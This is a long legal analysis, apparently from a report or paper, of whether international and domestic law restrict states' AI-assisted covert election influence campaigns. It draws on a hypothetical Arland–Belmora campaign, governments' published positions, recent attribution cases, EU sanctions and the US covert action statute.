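Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to "hold opinions without interference". The argument for applying it is strongest when a campaign secretly targets particular people, for example with a chatbot that befriends lonely voters. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, treats this right as absolute. But it has interpreted the right mainly as a ban on forcing people to hold or abandon an opinion, so it is unclear whether deceiving them would violate it. Article 19 also protects the freedom to receive information from abroad, which limits what the target state may block.

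Article 20 requires states to prohibit by law propaganda for war and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. This covers posts that urge a mob to burn a minority's homes, even if the posts do not amount to a use of force. A state that must forbid such incitement can hardly justify publishing it. The article does not cover ordinary political lies, and the United States accepted it only with a reservation that protects free speech.

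Article 25 gives citizens the right to vote in genuine elections that guarantee "the free expression of the will of the electors". In 1996 the Committee said voters should be able to form their opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind". Taken literally, that wording covers the fake personas, the fabricated video and the false polling dates. But the Committee was mainly describing what a state owes to its own voters, and its comments do not bind governments.

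Arland may also owe duties to people in Belmora. Article 2 of the covenant requires a state to respect the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States has long read this as requiring both conditions, so the covenant would not protect a foreigner abroad. The Committee extends protection to anyone within a state's power or effective control, wherever they are, and in 2004 the World Court accepted that the covenant can apply to what a state does outside its territory. Even on this broader view, Arland would have to control the voters in some sense. Soldiers holding a prisoner have that control, but it is a stretch to say that a ministry has it over people who read its posts.

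Some lawyers would ask instead whether the state's conduct directly and foreseeably affects a person's rights. The Committee moved toward this test for the right to life in 2018, but neither it nor governments have generally accepted the test for opinions and votes. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights looked instead at where the interference happened. It held that when British agencies intercepted foreigners' communications in Britain, they interfered with those people's privacy there, so the European Convention on Human Rights applied. This reasoning could help activists if a campaign keeps files on them and the state collected the material at home. It is less useful for persuasion, because people form their opinions where they live.

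The UK government accepts that human rights law governs what states do in cyberspace. Its 2021 statement highlights privacy, freedom of thought and freedom of expression, but does not settle what a state owes to people abroad. Some of the states most often accused of influence campaigns are not parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, and the United Arab Emirates has neither signed nor ratified it. Russia and Iran are parties.

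### What the provider's home state must do

A state can also be responsible for failing to act. In *Corfu Channel* the Court could not establish who had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. It based this on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. Lawyers call the care this obligation requires due diligence. The obligation can apply even when no one can prove who ran an operation, which makes it an attractive basis for claims over influence campaigns run by contractors and sympathisers.

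Bayer regards it as an open question whether a state's duty to prevent harm to other states from its territory applies to political interference. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, over fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States, the tribunal required serious injury and clear evidence. The *Corfu Channel* judgment refers only to other states' rights and does not require physical harm. Britain accepts that states should take reasonable steps against harmful activity on their territory, but it denies that state practice has yet created a binding rule of due diligence for cyberspace. The due diligence norm in the UN experts' 2015 report is voluntary.

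The most suggestive precedent is from 2016, when Ecuador cut off Julian Assange's internet access at its London embassy, where he was living. WikiLeaks, which he founded, had published leaked emails during the American presidential campaign. Milanovic suggested that Ecuador may have believed that the ban on intervention required it to stop him. Others thought Ecuador's motives were political, and Bayer finds one ambiguous case far too little to establish a duty.

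Suppose Arland writes its messages with a model supplied by a company in a third country, Norvia. Norvia has a duty to act only if Arland is violating Belmora's rights. Sending false polling dates violates those rights, but a campaign that consists only of personas arguing real views probably doesn't, so Norvia may leave it alone. The Tallinn experts would also require the operation to have serious adverse consequences for Belmora.

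Norvia must also know about the campaign. A private company's knowledge does not count as its government's, so an alert on the provider's monitoring system does not put Norvia in breach. Norvia has that knowledge once the company reports its findings or Belmora sends the evidence. The experts rejected a general duty to monitor networks, so Norvia does not have to read anyone's prompts in advance.

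Once it knows, Norvia has to take reasonable steps, though they don't have to succeed. Since the provider could cut off the ministry's account within hours, Norvia would find it hard to argue that acting was too burdensome. It would have a better excuse if the provider had its offices in Norvia but ran the model on computers elsewhere, because the duty concerns the use of territory. If the provider bans the account itself, Norvia has little left to do. The duty matters more when the company keeps supplying a paying state customer, but it binds only Norvia, so it doesn't oblige the company to act unless Norvia's own law does.

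### When the target government agrees

Under Article 20 of the International Law Commission's articles, a state that validly consents to another state's act cannot treat that act as a wrong against itself, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. If Belmora's government asks Arland to run covert accounts against a terrorist group's recruiters, Arland does not breach Belmora's sovereignty by running them. If Arland then uses the accounts against Belmora's opposition, it exceeds that consent.

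Someone who can speak for the state must consent freely, before or during the operation. Later approval may waive Belmora's claim but does not retroactively make the operation lawful. In *Nicaragua* the Court observed that a government may invite an intervention but the opposition may not, since little would remain of the rule against intervention if both could. An exiled party therefore cannot authorise a foreign state's campaign against the government that replaced it. A ruling party's campaign manager cannot consent for the state either, because a party is not the state.

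Consent is difficult to assess when a president secretly invites a foreign state to flood his country with accounts posing as citizens before his own re-election, or when a government welcomes covert support, as the one in the Central African Republic may have done. The president is deceiving the people he claims to speak for. But international law usually lets a head of state commit the state without asking whether he acts in its interest. His consent therefore probably defeats any claim based on sovereignty or intervention, because those rights belong to the state he represents.

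A government's consent does not defeat the other claims. Human rights belong to individuals, so a government cannot waive its citizens' right to a genuine election by agreement with another state. Self-determination belongs to the people, and the Commission includes it among the peremptory norms, the few rules that states cannot set aside by agreement. Consent cannot excuse a breach of those rules. If a president invites foreign hackers to change the vote count, the invitation is therefore no defence to a claim that they violated the people's right to self-determination.

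The claim that covert persuasion violates self-determination is weak. Under existing law, a government can probably consent to foreign help, even dishonest help, in persuading its own public, but not to a foreign state replacing the public's choice.

### Influence that nobody intended

All these rules concern what a state did or failed to do. *Algorithmic Foreign Influence* (Toma, 2025) argues that this misses much of the influence that people now live under. Before Kenya's 2022 election, for example, Mozilla researchers found more than 130 TikTok videos with ethnic hate speech and inflammatory content, which had over 4 million views in total. They found no foreign government behind the videos, only a recommendation system trained abroad to hold people's attention. Toma also mentions chatbots that refuse political questions and translation tools that handle minority languages badly.

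He proposes a legal category for such effects, based on how a system trained, hosted or governed abroad changes a country's political debate, regardless of intent. He compares it to environmental law, which often holds a polluter liable without proof of intent or negligence. The companies that develop, host or deploy the systems would be responsible.

Toma is right that a person misled by an algorithm may be as badly off as one misled by a spy, and a breach of sovereignty does not strictly require intent. But the larger obstacle is attribution. Having a Chinese parent company is not enough to make TikTok's recommendations China's conduct, and a translation tool's mistakes are not those of the United States. Calling them foreign interference would not make either state responsible. If people accepted the label, Kenya might claim a right to take countermeasures against a government that had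 done nothing.

It would also be hard to tell what the system had changed. A platform designed in Nairobi might have promoted the same videos, because angry content holds attention everywhere. Foreign films, newspapers and search engines also shape what people think without any government intending it, so a test based only on effects would help governments that censor the internet.

Toma wants companies to disclose how their systems work, assess their impact on elections and submit to independent audits. Kenya can require all of this from any company that operates there, under its own law and without accusing a foreign state of interference. The proposal is useful as regulation, but adopting it as a definition of interference would be harmful.

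If officials order a company to tilt a model's answers about a foreign election, the existing rules already apply.

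## Step five: what have governments said they accept?

Lawyers can argue that a fabricated scandal coerces voters, and governments' published positions show how much support that argument has. *A Compendium of Good Practices* (2024), a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes these positions as reference documents that help officials classify hostile cyber operations. They can also restrain other governments. Ney said in 2020 that Pentagon lawyers must "tread carefully" when reviewing a proposed operation, even if only a few states had publicly called that kind of activity a prohibited intervention.

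The European Union told the United Nations in July that more than 100 states had published positions, alone or jointly (EEAS, *EU Statement*, 2026). Only 37 had one of their own by October, so more than 60 have only a joint position, mostly that of the African Union or the EU. Neither text gives interference in an election as an example of prohibited intervention.

The table compares what governments have said about election interference and disinformation. CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention* quotes most of the passages. The EU's wording comes from the Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024), and the newest statement comes from a paper the Government of Slovenia published in 2026. Governments that mention only the voting process come first, then those that cover some kinds of persuasion, then those that give only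 a general test.

| Government | Year | Example given | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2018 | Manipulating the electoral system to alter a result | Coercive intervention in matters at the heart of sovereignty |
| United Kingdom | 2021 | The same | Coercion, "depending on the circumstances" |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | Disrupting the systems that count votes, or preventing voter registration | Depriving a state of control, even if it is not forced into any particular act |
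| United States | 2016 | Interfering with a country's ability to hold an election, or manipulating the result | Coercion, under a "relatively narrow rule" |
| United States | 2020 | The same | Coercion in a state's core functions; no consensus on the rule's exact scope |
| United States | 2021 | The same, and possibly coercive interference with health protection, such as vaccine research | As in 2016 |
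| Israel | 2020 | The American election example | Coercion, traditionally with a high threshold |
| Canada | 2022 | Disabling an election commission days before a vote | Effects that deprive, compel or impose an outcome; propaganda does not count |
| New Zealand | 2020 | Changing the vote tally; long, coordinated disinformation that significantly undermines a pandemic response | Significant effects, and an intention to deprive the state of control |
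| Germany | 2021 | Disinformation that incites riots and so impedes an election | Scale and effects comparable to coercion offline, and intent |
| Poland | 2022 | Wide-scale, targeted disinformation, particularly if it causes civil unrest | Coercion aimed at the state's own decisions |
| Austria | 2024 | False corruption claims, spread on a large scale, that bring down a government | Compelling a state to change its behaviour |
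| Norway | 2021 | Swaying voters unduly by leaking hacked documents | Compulsion; in elections, intent to alter the result |
| Costa Rica | 2023 | Misleading voters about the vote, candidates, polls or results | Coercive intent, methods or effects; any one is enough |
| Iran | 2020 | "Engineering" public opinion on the eve of an election; mass messages to voters | None stated for elections |
| France | 2019 | None on elections | Actual or possible harm to the political, economic, social or cultural system |
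| Netherlands | 2019 | Influencing elections through social media, as an example of the problem | Compelling a state to act as it otherwise would not; definition unsettled |
| China | 2021 | Helping separatists through information technology | Intervention in a state's "rights to survival, security and development" |
| African Union | 2024 | None on elections; the rule covers "instruments of information" | Restraints on a state's will; a failed attempt is enough |
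| European Union | 2024 | Coercive interference with computer systems and networks | Coercion "could mean" compelling a state to act or not to act |
| Slovenia | 2026 | Undermining critical services; manipulating a state's internal processes | Intentionally depriving a state of the ability to control or govern |
| Russia | 2026 | None | None; it wants a binding treaty |

None of these passages mentions artificial intelligence. Governments wrote most of them before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but the Austrian, African, European and Slovenian texts are later. The EU's closest reference is a remark in its introduction that emerging technologies are making malicious activity more complex.

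### Interfering with the vote

Governments agree most about tampering with the voting process. Most states that give an election example, including the United States, Israel, Iran, Australia, Denmark and the Czech Republic, would treat altering an election result as a prohibited intervention.

Some governments' positions are less definite than the examples suggest. In 2018 Britain said that manipulating an electoral system "must surely be" a breach, but in 2021 it said that such an operation could be one, depending on the circumstances. Austria says that manipulating results could break the rule if the aim is to make a state change a government policy against its will. Read literally, that condition excludes secret tampering by a state that makes no demand. The 2022 British speech covers such tampering because it treats loss of control as enough for coercion. Slovenia also defines coercion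 as loss of control but adds that an intervention should aim to change the target's behaviour, so its position could be read as including or excluding such tampering.

Arland's text messages with the wrong polling date fit several of the published positions. New Zealand's example of depriving a significant part of the electorate of the ability to vote covers them well, and Costa Rica refers to misleading people about the vote itself. Britain's examples concern computer systems, but it describes its list as incomplete.

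### Persuading people with falsehoods

Governments divide much more sharply over lies that leave the voting process intact.

Britain, Canada, Denmark and Norway all distinguish persuasion from coercion. Denmark considers an effort coercive only if it is designed to have a "decisive impact" on a matter reserved to the target state. The British speech of 2022 describes influencing other countries as a routine and legitimate part of international relations. Governments that draw this distinction want to protect criticism from abroad, but many also run their own information campaigns, which gives them a practical reason to keep the rule narrow.

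Germany, Poland, New Zealand and Austria say disinformation can break the rule if it does enough damage to public life. Germany compares disinformation that causes riots to support for insurgents, which brings it close to the conduct the World Court condemned in *Nicaragua*. Austria goes further, saying a foreign state would break the rule if it spread false stories about corruption to make people distrust their government and the government eventually resigned. The example involves no violence or tampering with voting machines. It is hard to square with Austria's own test, which requires an attempt to compel the state to change its behaviour, because a foreign state may sow distrust only to weaken a rival.

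Costa Rica comes closest to treating electoral disinformation as unlawful in itself, but it says only that such disinformation *may* breach the rule. In its view, coercion can deprive a state of the capacity to make "free and informed choices", and the possible means include false news and subversive propaganda.

Norway says that merely persuasive activity is not intervention, but that hacking confidential material and publishing it to alter an election result is. This example is unusual because the leaked documents can be genuine. On Norway's view, the release of stolen Democratic Party emails in 2016 would have been a prohibited intervention if Russia intended to change the result. The published American positions do not go that far.

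Governments would judge Arland's fabricated video of Castell taking a bribe differently. Canada would probably class it as propaganda. Germany would need to see serious consequences, such as riots or large groups of voters staying at home. Austria's example involves the same kind of lie but ends with the fall of a government, whereas Castell is only a candidate. On Costa Rica's reading, the video may well be a prohibited intervention. Iran would condemn it if Arland released it just before the vote.

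Costa Rica's opinion would not bind Arland. But if Arland had published the same opinion, it would find it hard to defend the video as lawful.

Governments also disagree about campaigns that fail. Most lawyers who have examined the question conclude that an attempt is enough, and the African Union and Costa Rica agree. Romania's 2021 position requires a causal link between the coercive act and an effect on the target state's affairs. New Zealand requires significant effects, and Germany's broadest election example covers only operations that "aim at and result in" a substantive disturbance of the political system. Most known AI-run campaigns reach almost nobody, so they would rarely count under those three positions.

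### Why China, Russia and Iran protect information itself

China's 2021 text protects a state's security and development, and it forbids others to use information technology to support separatists or undermine social stability. It does not mention elections or coercion. Iran's position, which its armed forces issued, condemns efforts to destabilise governments and gives every state the right to use its mass media to advance its own interests. In both texts, the law protects the government's hold on public order, which foreign information can threaten even if it is true.

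Russia has pressed a similar idea since 1998. Its preferred term, "information security", covers content as well as computers. In 2009 Russia, China and four Central Asian states signed an agreement under the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body. The agreement lists among the threats the spread of information harmful to other states' political systems and their spiritual, moral and cultural life. In 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct at the UN that would have had states help curb such information.

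These governments see controlling what their citizens read as part of governing, and they have blamed foreign influence for uprisings against allied or neighbouring governments. Wadephul (2025), in *Speech by Foreign Minister Wadephul at the “MSC in Berlin”-event*, recalled a "constant Russian lament" about Western plots to influence Russian society, and replied that Russia was the one spending millions to subvert democratic processes.

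Authoritarian governments are not the only ones that have wanted to protect their country's information. In the 1970s and 1980s, many newly independent states objected that a few Western agencies supplied most of their foreign news. The General Assembly's 1981 declaration on intervention reflected that complaint and gave "States and peoples" the right to free access to information and to develop their own media. Iran's text closely follows that passage but omits the references to peoples and free access, so the right belongs only to the state.

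If the law protected stability, truth would be no defence. An accurate foreign report that a minister had stolen public money could undermine a government more than a forgery. The English version of Iran's text is awkward, but it appears to forbid anything that impedes a state's information control systems, which could include software for getting round internet filters. A government that accepted this view could describe a foreign broadcaster as an unlawful intervention, jam its signal and call the jamming a lawful response. Austria takes the opposite approach and expressly protects officials who openly criticise another country's human rights record on social media.

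Supporters of the broad view also do some things that it prohibits. If an Iranian ministry sent mass messages to foreign voters to sway an election, it would break the rule as Iran's own armed forces describe it.

### Germany accuses Russia

Germany published one of the most detailed positions on the subject and then publicly blamed Russia in 2021 and again in 2025 for interfering with its elections.

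The 2021 accusation concerned Ghostwriter, a group that combines hacking with disinformation. *Germany Calls Out Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Attacks* (Sinha, 2024) describes reports that the group had sent phishing emails to seven members of the federal parliament and 31 members of state parliaments. On 6 September, three weeks before the federal election, the foreign ministry attributed the group's activity to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The ministry called the activity "unacceptable" and a threat to democratic decision-making, but did not accuse Russia of breaking international law.

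Sinha thinks Germany's legal position explains this wording. The attack caused no damage, the attempt to steal politicians' identities had apparently failed, and the ministry itself described the emails as possible preparation for a disinformation campaign. Sinha therefore classifies the operation as an unfriendly act. Germany could have responded with unfriendly steps of its own but did not, whereas the United States had expelled ten Russian diplomats that April over hacking and interference in its 2020 election.

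Germany's accusation in December 2025 was more serious because this campaign had reached the public. The Russian propaganda group Storm-1516 had targeted the federal election that February. *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged election interference and cyberattacks* (Issel and Blackburn, 2025) reports that the group accused the Green politician Robert Habeck, without evidence, of taking part in a multimillion-euro corruption scandal. Manipulated videos showed postal ballots from Leipzig that left out the far-right party AfD. According to WTOP's *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged sabotage, cyberattacks and election interference* (2025), foreign ministry spokesman Martin Giese also listed deepfake images, invented witness statements and artificially generated investigations among the campaign's methods.

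The ministry summoned the Russian ambassador, who denied the accusations. Giese came close to making a legal charge. Online.UA's *Germany accuses Russia of large-scale cyberattack and disinformation campaign* quotes him as saying that Russia had tried to influence and destabilise Germany's "internal affairs", a phrase from the rule on intervention. But in a post reproduced in Insurance Journal's *Germany Summons Russian Envoy Over Surge in Cyberattacks* (2025), the ministry accused Russia of "hybrid actions" and "information manipulation". In the reported statements, the ministry mentioned neither the ban on intervention nor sovereignty.

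"Hybrid" is a political word for a mixture of hostile methods, and using it has no legal consequences. "Foreign interference" is only slightly more useful as a legal term. *Strengthening International Norms on Cyber Election Interference* points out that international law does not explicitly define it, although national laws do.

Germany also promised "a series of countermeasures", probably using the word in its ordinary rather than its legal sense. It specified support for new European sanctions on individuals, which a government can normally impose without accusing anyone of a breach.

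Germany's own position gave it little basis for a stronger charge. The election went ahead, Leipzig's authorities promptly rejected the claims about ballots, and there is no public evidence that the stories caused unrest or kept large groups from voting. Germany might have had a better case that the fake ballot videos interfered with the running of the election, and so with its sovereignty, but it did not publicly argue this either.

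### Romania and Japan

Romania's president declassified intelligence papers describing aggressive Russian "hybrid" actions against the country before the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election on 6 December 2024. Even if the papers had proved that Russia ran the TikTok campaign, Romania's 2021 position would still have required proof of coercion and of an effect on the country's affairs.

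The official responses used other laws. On 17 December the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, over its handling of election risks. In March 2025 Romania expelled Russia's military attaché and his deputy for activities contrary to the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. Romania was citing international law, but a rule about how diplomats behave in the country that receives them. A government can expel a diplomat without giving any reason, so Romania did not have to prove who had interfered with the vote.

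The public evidence of the plan against Sanae Takaichi came from OpenAI, and a company cannot invoke China's responsibility on Japan's behalf. Japan's 2021 position would be of limited use to its government because it requires coercion, and its example is a cyber operation that damages or disables critical infrastructure. Memes with a hundred views and complaints from invented residents fall far short of that.

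China could also use its own position to reverse the accusation. Takaichi had criticised the treatment of people in Inner Mongolia, a Chinese region with a large Mongol minority. A government that sees outside support for minorities as a threat to its territorial integrity might call that criticism interference. On the Austrian view, her remarks were lawful.

### Sanctions on the people who spread the messages

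Europe has most often responded to Russian influence campaigns by sanctioning people and organisations. On 8 October 2024 the EU created a sanctions framework for what it calls Russia's destabilising activities. According to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes at Russian propaganda tools with sanctions against hybrid operations* (2026), the sanctions list had grown to 69 people and 19 organisations by April 2026. The EU has frozen the organisations' assets and bars EU citizens and companies from giving them money.

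The list covers very different kinds of conduct. European Interest's *EU issues first listings in response to Russian hybrid threats* reports that the first names included a GRU unit that the EU holds responsible for assassinations and the Groupe Panafricain pour le Commerce et l'Investissement, which ran a disinformation network in the Central African Republic and Burkina Faso. In July 2025 the EU added RTRS, Russia's state broadcasting network, for its role in replacing Ukrainian broadcasts (EEAS, *Russian hybrid threats*, 2025).

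On 15 December 2025, three days after Germany summoned the ambassador, the EU sanctioned another twelve people and two organisations. Ukrinform's *EU imposes sanctions on Russian propagandists, those responsible for cyberattacks* reports that the twelve included foreign-policy analysts at institutions close to the Kremlin.

To put someone on this list, the EU must find that the person supported conduct that undermines the EU's values or security. It does not have to show coercion or any breach of international law. The sanctions are therefore weak evidence that the EU regards influence campaigns as unlawful interventions.

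The list also includes people who speak openly. EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats* names the television presenters Dmitry Guberniev, Ekaterina Andreeva and Maria Sittel, who work on Russian propaganda channels or host propaganda events. Open broadcasts like theirs are not prohibited interventions on most readings of the rule. According to EEAS, the EU listed the media platform Euromore in April 2026, partly for publishing material that challenged the legitimacy of EU institutions. Such challenges are ordinary political speech when citizens make them. The EU also accused Euromore of spreading Russian disinformation, which is a stronger reason for listing it.

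In practice, then, the EU sometimes penalises foreign information because of its content, although it does not claim that international law forbids the content.

Governments often complain about covert influence campaigns but rarely name a rule that was broken. They may believe that most covert persuasion is lawful. Alternatively, they may think it is unlawful but lack the evidence to say so, or want to keep the same methods available to themselves. Sinha's explanation of the Ghostwriter statement supports the first interpretation for Germany. In general the evidence doesn't show which interpretation is right, but either way governments have done little to turn the broader readings of coercion into law.

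### The talks at the United Nations

A UN working group on cyber security ended in July 2025 after five years. The General Assembly then endorsed a permanent successor, usually called the Global Mechanism, in resolution 80/16. The Mechanism held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, chairs it for its first two years.

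States in the new UN Global Mechanism still disagree about whether they need new binding rules. Russia wants legally binding agreements. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from a Russian information security association, recommends that new obligations draw on a proposed UN convention on the subject. The EU replied in July that existing law is "fit for purpose". EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, from an EU-funded research project, explains that the Mechanism decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

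Some opposition to a treaty comes from doubt that Russia would obey one. There is also a risk that negotiators who started from the Russian idea of information security would agree to restrict speech that most democracies allow, in return for limits on covert campaigns that would be very hard to verify.

UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* lists disinformation among the delegations' main concerns in July. It also cites France, Japan and Brazil as examples of states that said AI can make malicious operations more powerful, including by producing convincing deepfakes at scale. Some delegations asked the Mechanism not to duplicate UN talks on AI governance, which López also co-chairs.

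Much of the detailed work now moves to two informal groups, which meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. Australia and Egypt lead the group on emerging threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the group on helping states build their defences. Disinformation fits neither subject well unless delegations treat elections as critical infrastructure. Outside experts may also have trouble contributing, because states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part and did not have to give reasons.

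EU Cyber Direct expects modest results, such as a directory of national contacts that works in a crisis and a shared understanding of how existing norms apply to ransomware. The first review conference, in the fifth year of the cycle, will examine how the Mechanism works. Individual governments can move faster. Belgium published its first position in 2025, and ComplexDiscovery reports that Estonia plans to revise its position. Estonia's 2021 text already lists elections as a protected matter, so Estonia could use the revision to state whether lying to voters is ever enough.

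## Step six: what does the sending state's own law allow?

Governments' published positions concern their duties to other states. An official planning an influence campaign usually worries more about domestic law, because breaking it can end a career or lead to prison. Domestic law may be stricter or more permissive than international law.

Under Article 3 of the International Law Commission's articles, international law alone decides whether a state's act is internationally wrongful, even if the act is lawful under the state's own law. Suppose the CIA, rather than Arland's ministry, had sent the false voting dates to 400,000 Belmorans. If the president had properly approved the operation, the officers would probably have broken no American law, but Belmora could still call it a prohibited intervention and take countermeasures. If the CIA had instead run the 20,000 personas without the president's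 approval, the officers would have broken American law, although the campaign would probably have breached no settled rule of international law.

"Lawful" in a contract can therefore mean two things. A government customer will normally take it to mean lawful under its own law, because its lawyers apply that law every day and its courts would probably hear any dispute.

### The covert action statute

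The United States publishes much of its law on covert influence. Congress passed the current statute in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as government activity to influence "political, economic, or military conditions abroad" when the government intends to hide its role. Using invented citizens to defeat a foreign presidential candidate fits that definition.

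Before any covert action begins, the president must determine that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. The president records this in a document called a finding. In an emergency, the written finding can follow within 48 hours of the decision, but a finding generally cannot approve action already taken. Without a finding, no agency may spend money on the action.

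The finding must list the agencies that take a significant part and specify whether the government expects to use outsiders who are not its contractors and not subject to its rules. It need not name individual companies, so a provider could supply the model for a campaign without being named.

A finding cannot authorise anything that violates the Constitution or a federal statute. The law also forbids covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". If the CIA plants a false story about Castell in a Belmoran newspaper and American papers repeat it, the agency has broken this rule only if it intended to influence Americans. That is hard to prove when the story is in English and on a platform that Americans use.

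The statute does not mention international law.

### The Pentagon's separate route

The definition of covert action excludes "traditional diplomatic or military activities". It was unclear whether secret military propaganda in peacetime qualified until Congress passed section 1631 of the defence authorisation act for 2020, now in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor*. The section affirms that the defence secretary may conduct clandestine operations in the "information environment" to defend the United States, its allies and its interests, including where there is no fighting. Influence is one of the listed purposes. The section classes these operations as traditional military activities, so the covert action rules don't apply to them.

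Chesney (2019), in *Covert Military Information Operations and the New NDAA*, objects to the word "clandestine". It normally describes an operation whose existence is secret, while "covert" describes one whose sponsor is secret. A persona campaign is covert in the ordinary sense, because people have to see a persona's posts to be persuaded by them. It can still be clandestine under section 1631, because Congress defined the word to include operations that the government does not intend to acknowledge.

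Another clause provides that section 1631 neither limits nor expands the secretary's authority. In practice, the section mainly affects who approves a campaign and which members of Congress hear about it.

| | Covert action | Clandestine military information operation |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The president, in a finding | The president or the defence secretary |
| Who in Congress is told | The intelligence committees; in extraordinary circumstances, only eight senior members and anyone the president adds | The defence committees |
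| When | Before the action starts, unless the president withholds notice and later explains why | In quarterly briefings, and within 48 hours after a new plan for military information support begins |
| American audiences | No action intended to influence US politics, opinion, policies or media | No money for clandestine information support designed to do so |
| International law | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though the briefings must cover relevant legal limits |

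Chesney thought requiring only quarterly briefings was a mistake, since Congress already required notice of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours. In 2022 Congress added the 48-hour rule and the spending ban shown in the table to the U.S. Code. Neither applied when the military began its anti-vaccine campaign in the Philippines in 2020. The notice must describe the target audience, the methods and the cost, but it covers a whole plan rather than each operation, and Congress receives it after the plan has started.

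### Does international law bind the president at home?

In 2013 the Senate Intelligence Committee asked Caroline Krass, the nominee for CIA general counsel, when covert action must comply with treaties. She replied, in *Additional Prehearing Questions for Ms. Caroline D. Krass* (2013), that Congress had ruled out breaches of the Constitution and statutes. It had not stopped the president from authorising a breach of customary international law or of a "non-self-executing" treaty, which American courts will not enforce until Congress passes a law to implement it. She added that the United States complies with international law "to the extent possible" in covert action. In written follow-up answers, she promised to tell the CIA's director how international law bears on a proposed action, so that officials could discuss whether to recommend it anyway. On this view, a breach of international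 law is a policy drawback to weigh.

Joshua Simmons, a later nominee for the same post, used the same phrase in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Joshua Simmons* (2025). Combe (2016), a Marine Corps lawyer, goes further, arguing that the covert action statute gives positive domestic authority to violate customary international law and non-self-executing treaties that Congress has not written into law.

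The best-known statement of presidential power is a 1989 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises the executive branch on the law. *Authority of the Federal Bureau of Investigation to Override International Law* concluded that the president could order the FBI to arrest people abroad without the host country's consent, even if the arrests broke customary international law or Article 2(4) of the UN Charter.

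Critics have attacked the treaty part of that opinion most. The Constitution makes "all Treaties" the supreme law of the land and requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Opinio Juris' *Contra CIA, Non-Self-Executing Treaties Are Still the Supreme Law of the Land* (2015) applies this to treaties that courts cannot enforce, since officials must also obey the many statutes that give nobody a right to sue. Just Security's *Maduro Capture Operation and the President’s Duty to Faithfully Execute U.N. Charter* adds that the Justice Department avoided the opinion's reasoning in court, and that in 2008 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote that the president must execute all treaties, self-executing or not. However, a passage in the Supreme Court's 2008 judgment in *Medellín v. Texas* suggests that non-self-executing treaties are not domestic law until Congress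 implements them.

The critics have the stronger case on the Charter, but it helps them less with influence campaigns, because the rules on intervention and sovereignty are mainly customary and the Supremacy Clause lists treaties but not custom. In 1900 the Supreme Court held in *The Paquete Habana* that international law is part of American law, and that courts apply custom where there is no treaty and "no controlling executive or legislative act". A finding signed by the president looks like a controlling executive act. *Presidential Authority to Displace Customary International Law* (Pregent, 1990), an Army lawyer's thesis, disputes this and calls the 1989 opinion "a Department of Justice fantasy". But nothing since then has settled the question against the president.

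Some of the relevant rules are in treaties. The Charter of the Organization of American States forbids its members to intervene in each other's affairs, so the critics' argument would apply to an American campaign in Brazil, for example. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects self-determination and voting rights, is also a treaty, but the United States declared on ratifying it that its main articles were not self-executing.

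The executive branch can also approve an operation without deciding whether it complies with international law. In December 2025, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) reviewed the plan for the military operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. According to Opinio Juris' *A Truly Bizarre Invocation of the “Unwilling or Unable” Test* (2026), the opinion defended the operation under domestic law while stating that OLC had "not reached a definitive conclusion" on how international law would apply. Government lawyers could surely also leave that question open for a campaign run through fake accounts, which is much less drastic than an invasion.

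### Britain and China

In 2023 Britain's National Cyber Force, which draws on the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, published a "doctrine of cognitive effect" for some of the country's covert influence work. The aim is to change how adversaries behave by interfering with the information they rely on, for instance so that members of a hostile group stop trusting their data or one another. The target often need not know about the interference. The published examples concern terrorists, criminals and hostile states rather than ordinary voters.

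Section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets a minister authorise the intelligence agencies involved to carry out acts abroad that would otherwise expose their officers to liability in the United Kingdom. The minister must be satisfied that the acts are necessary for the agency's work and that their likely consequences are reasonable. The authorisation removes liability only under British law.

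The British government also promises that the force will follow international law, a firmer commitment than "to the extent possible". But the promise covers only the law as Britain reads it, and Britain does not recognise a separate rule on sovereignty in cyberspace.

China's law places fewer limits on such work. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 lets intelligence agencies use "necessary" methods at home and abroad, in accordance with law, and requires organisations and citizens to support them. It contains general duties to respect human rights, but it sets no special procedure for approving a campaign aimed at a foreign public and does not require agencies to tell the legislature about one. Supervision is largely internal. A Chinese model provider would therefore have little legal basis for refusing to help with an intelligence agency's campaign.

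A constitution's wording is a poor guide to how a state behaves. Russia's constitution makes generally recognised principles of international law part of the country's legal system, a clearer commitment than anything in the American covert action statute, but this did not prevent the Doppelgänger influence campaign.

### Who reviews these operations?

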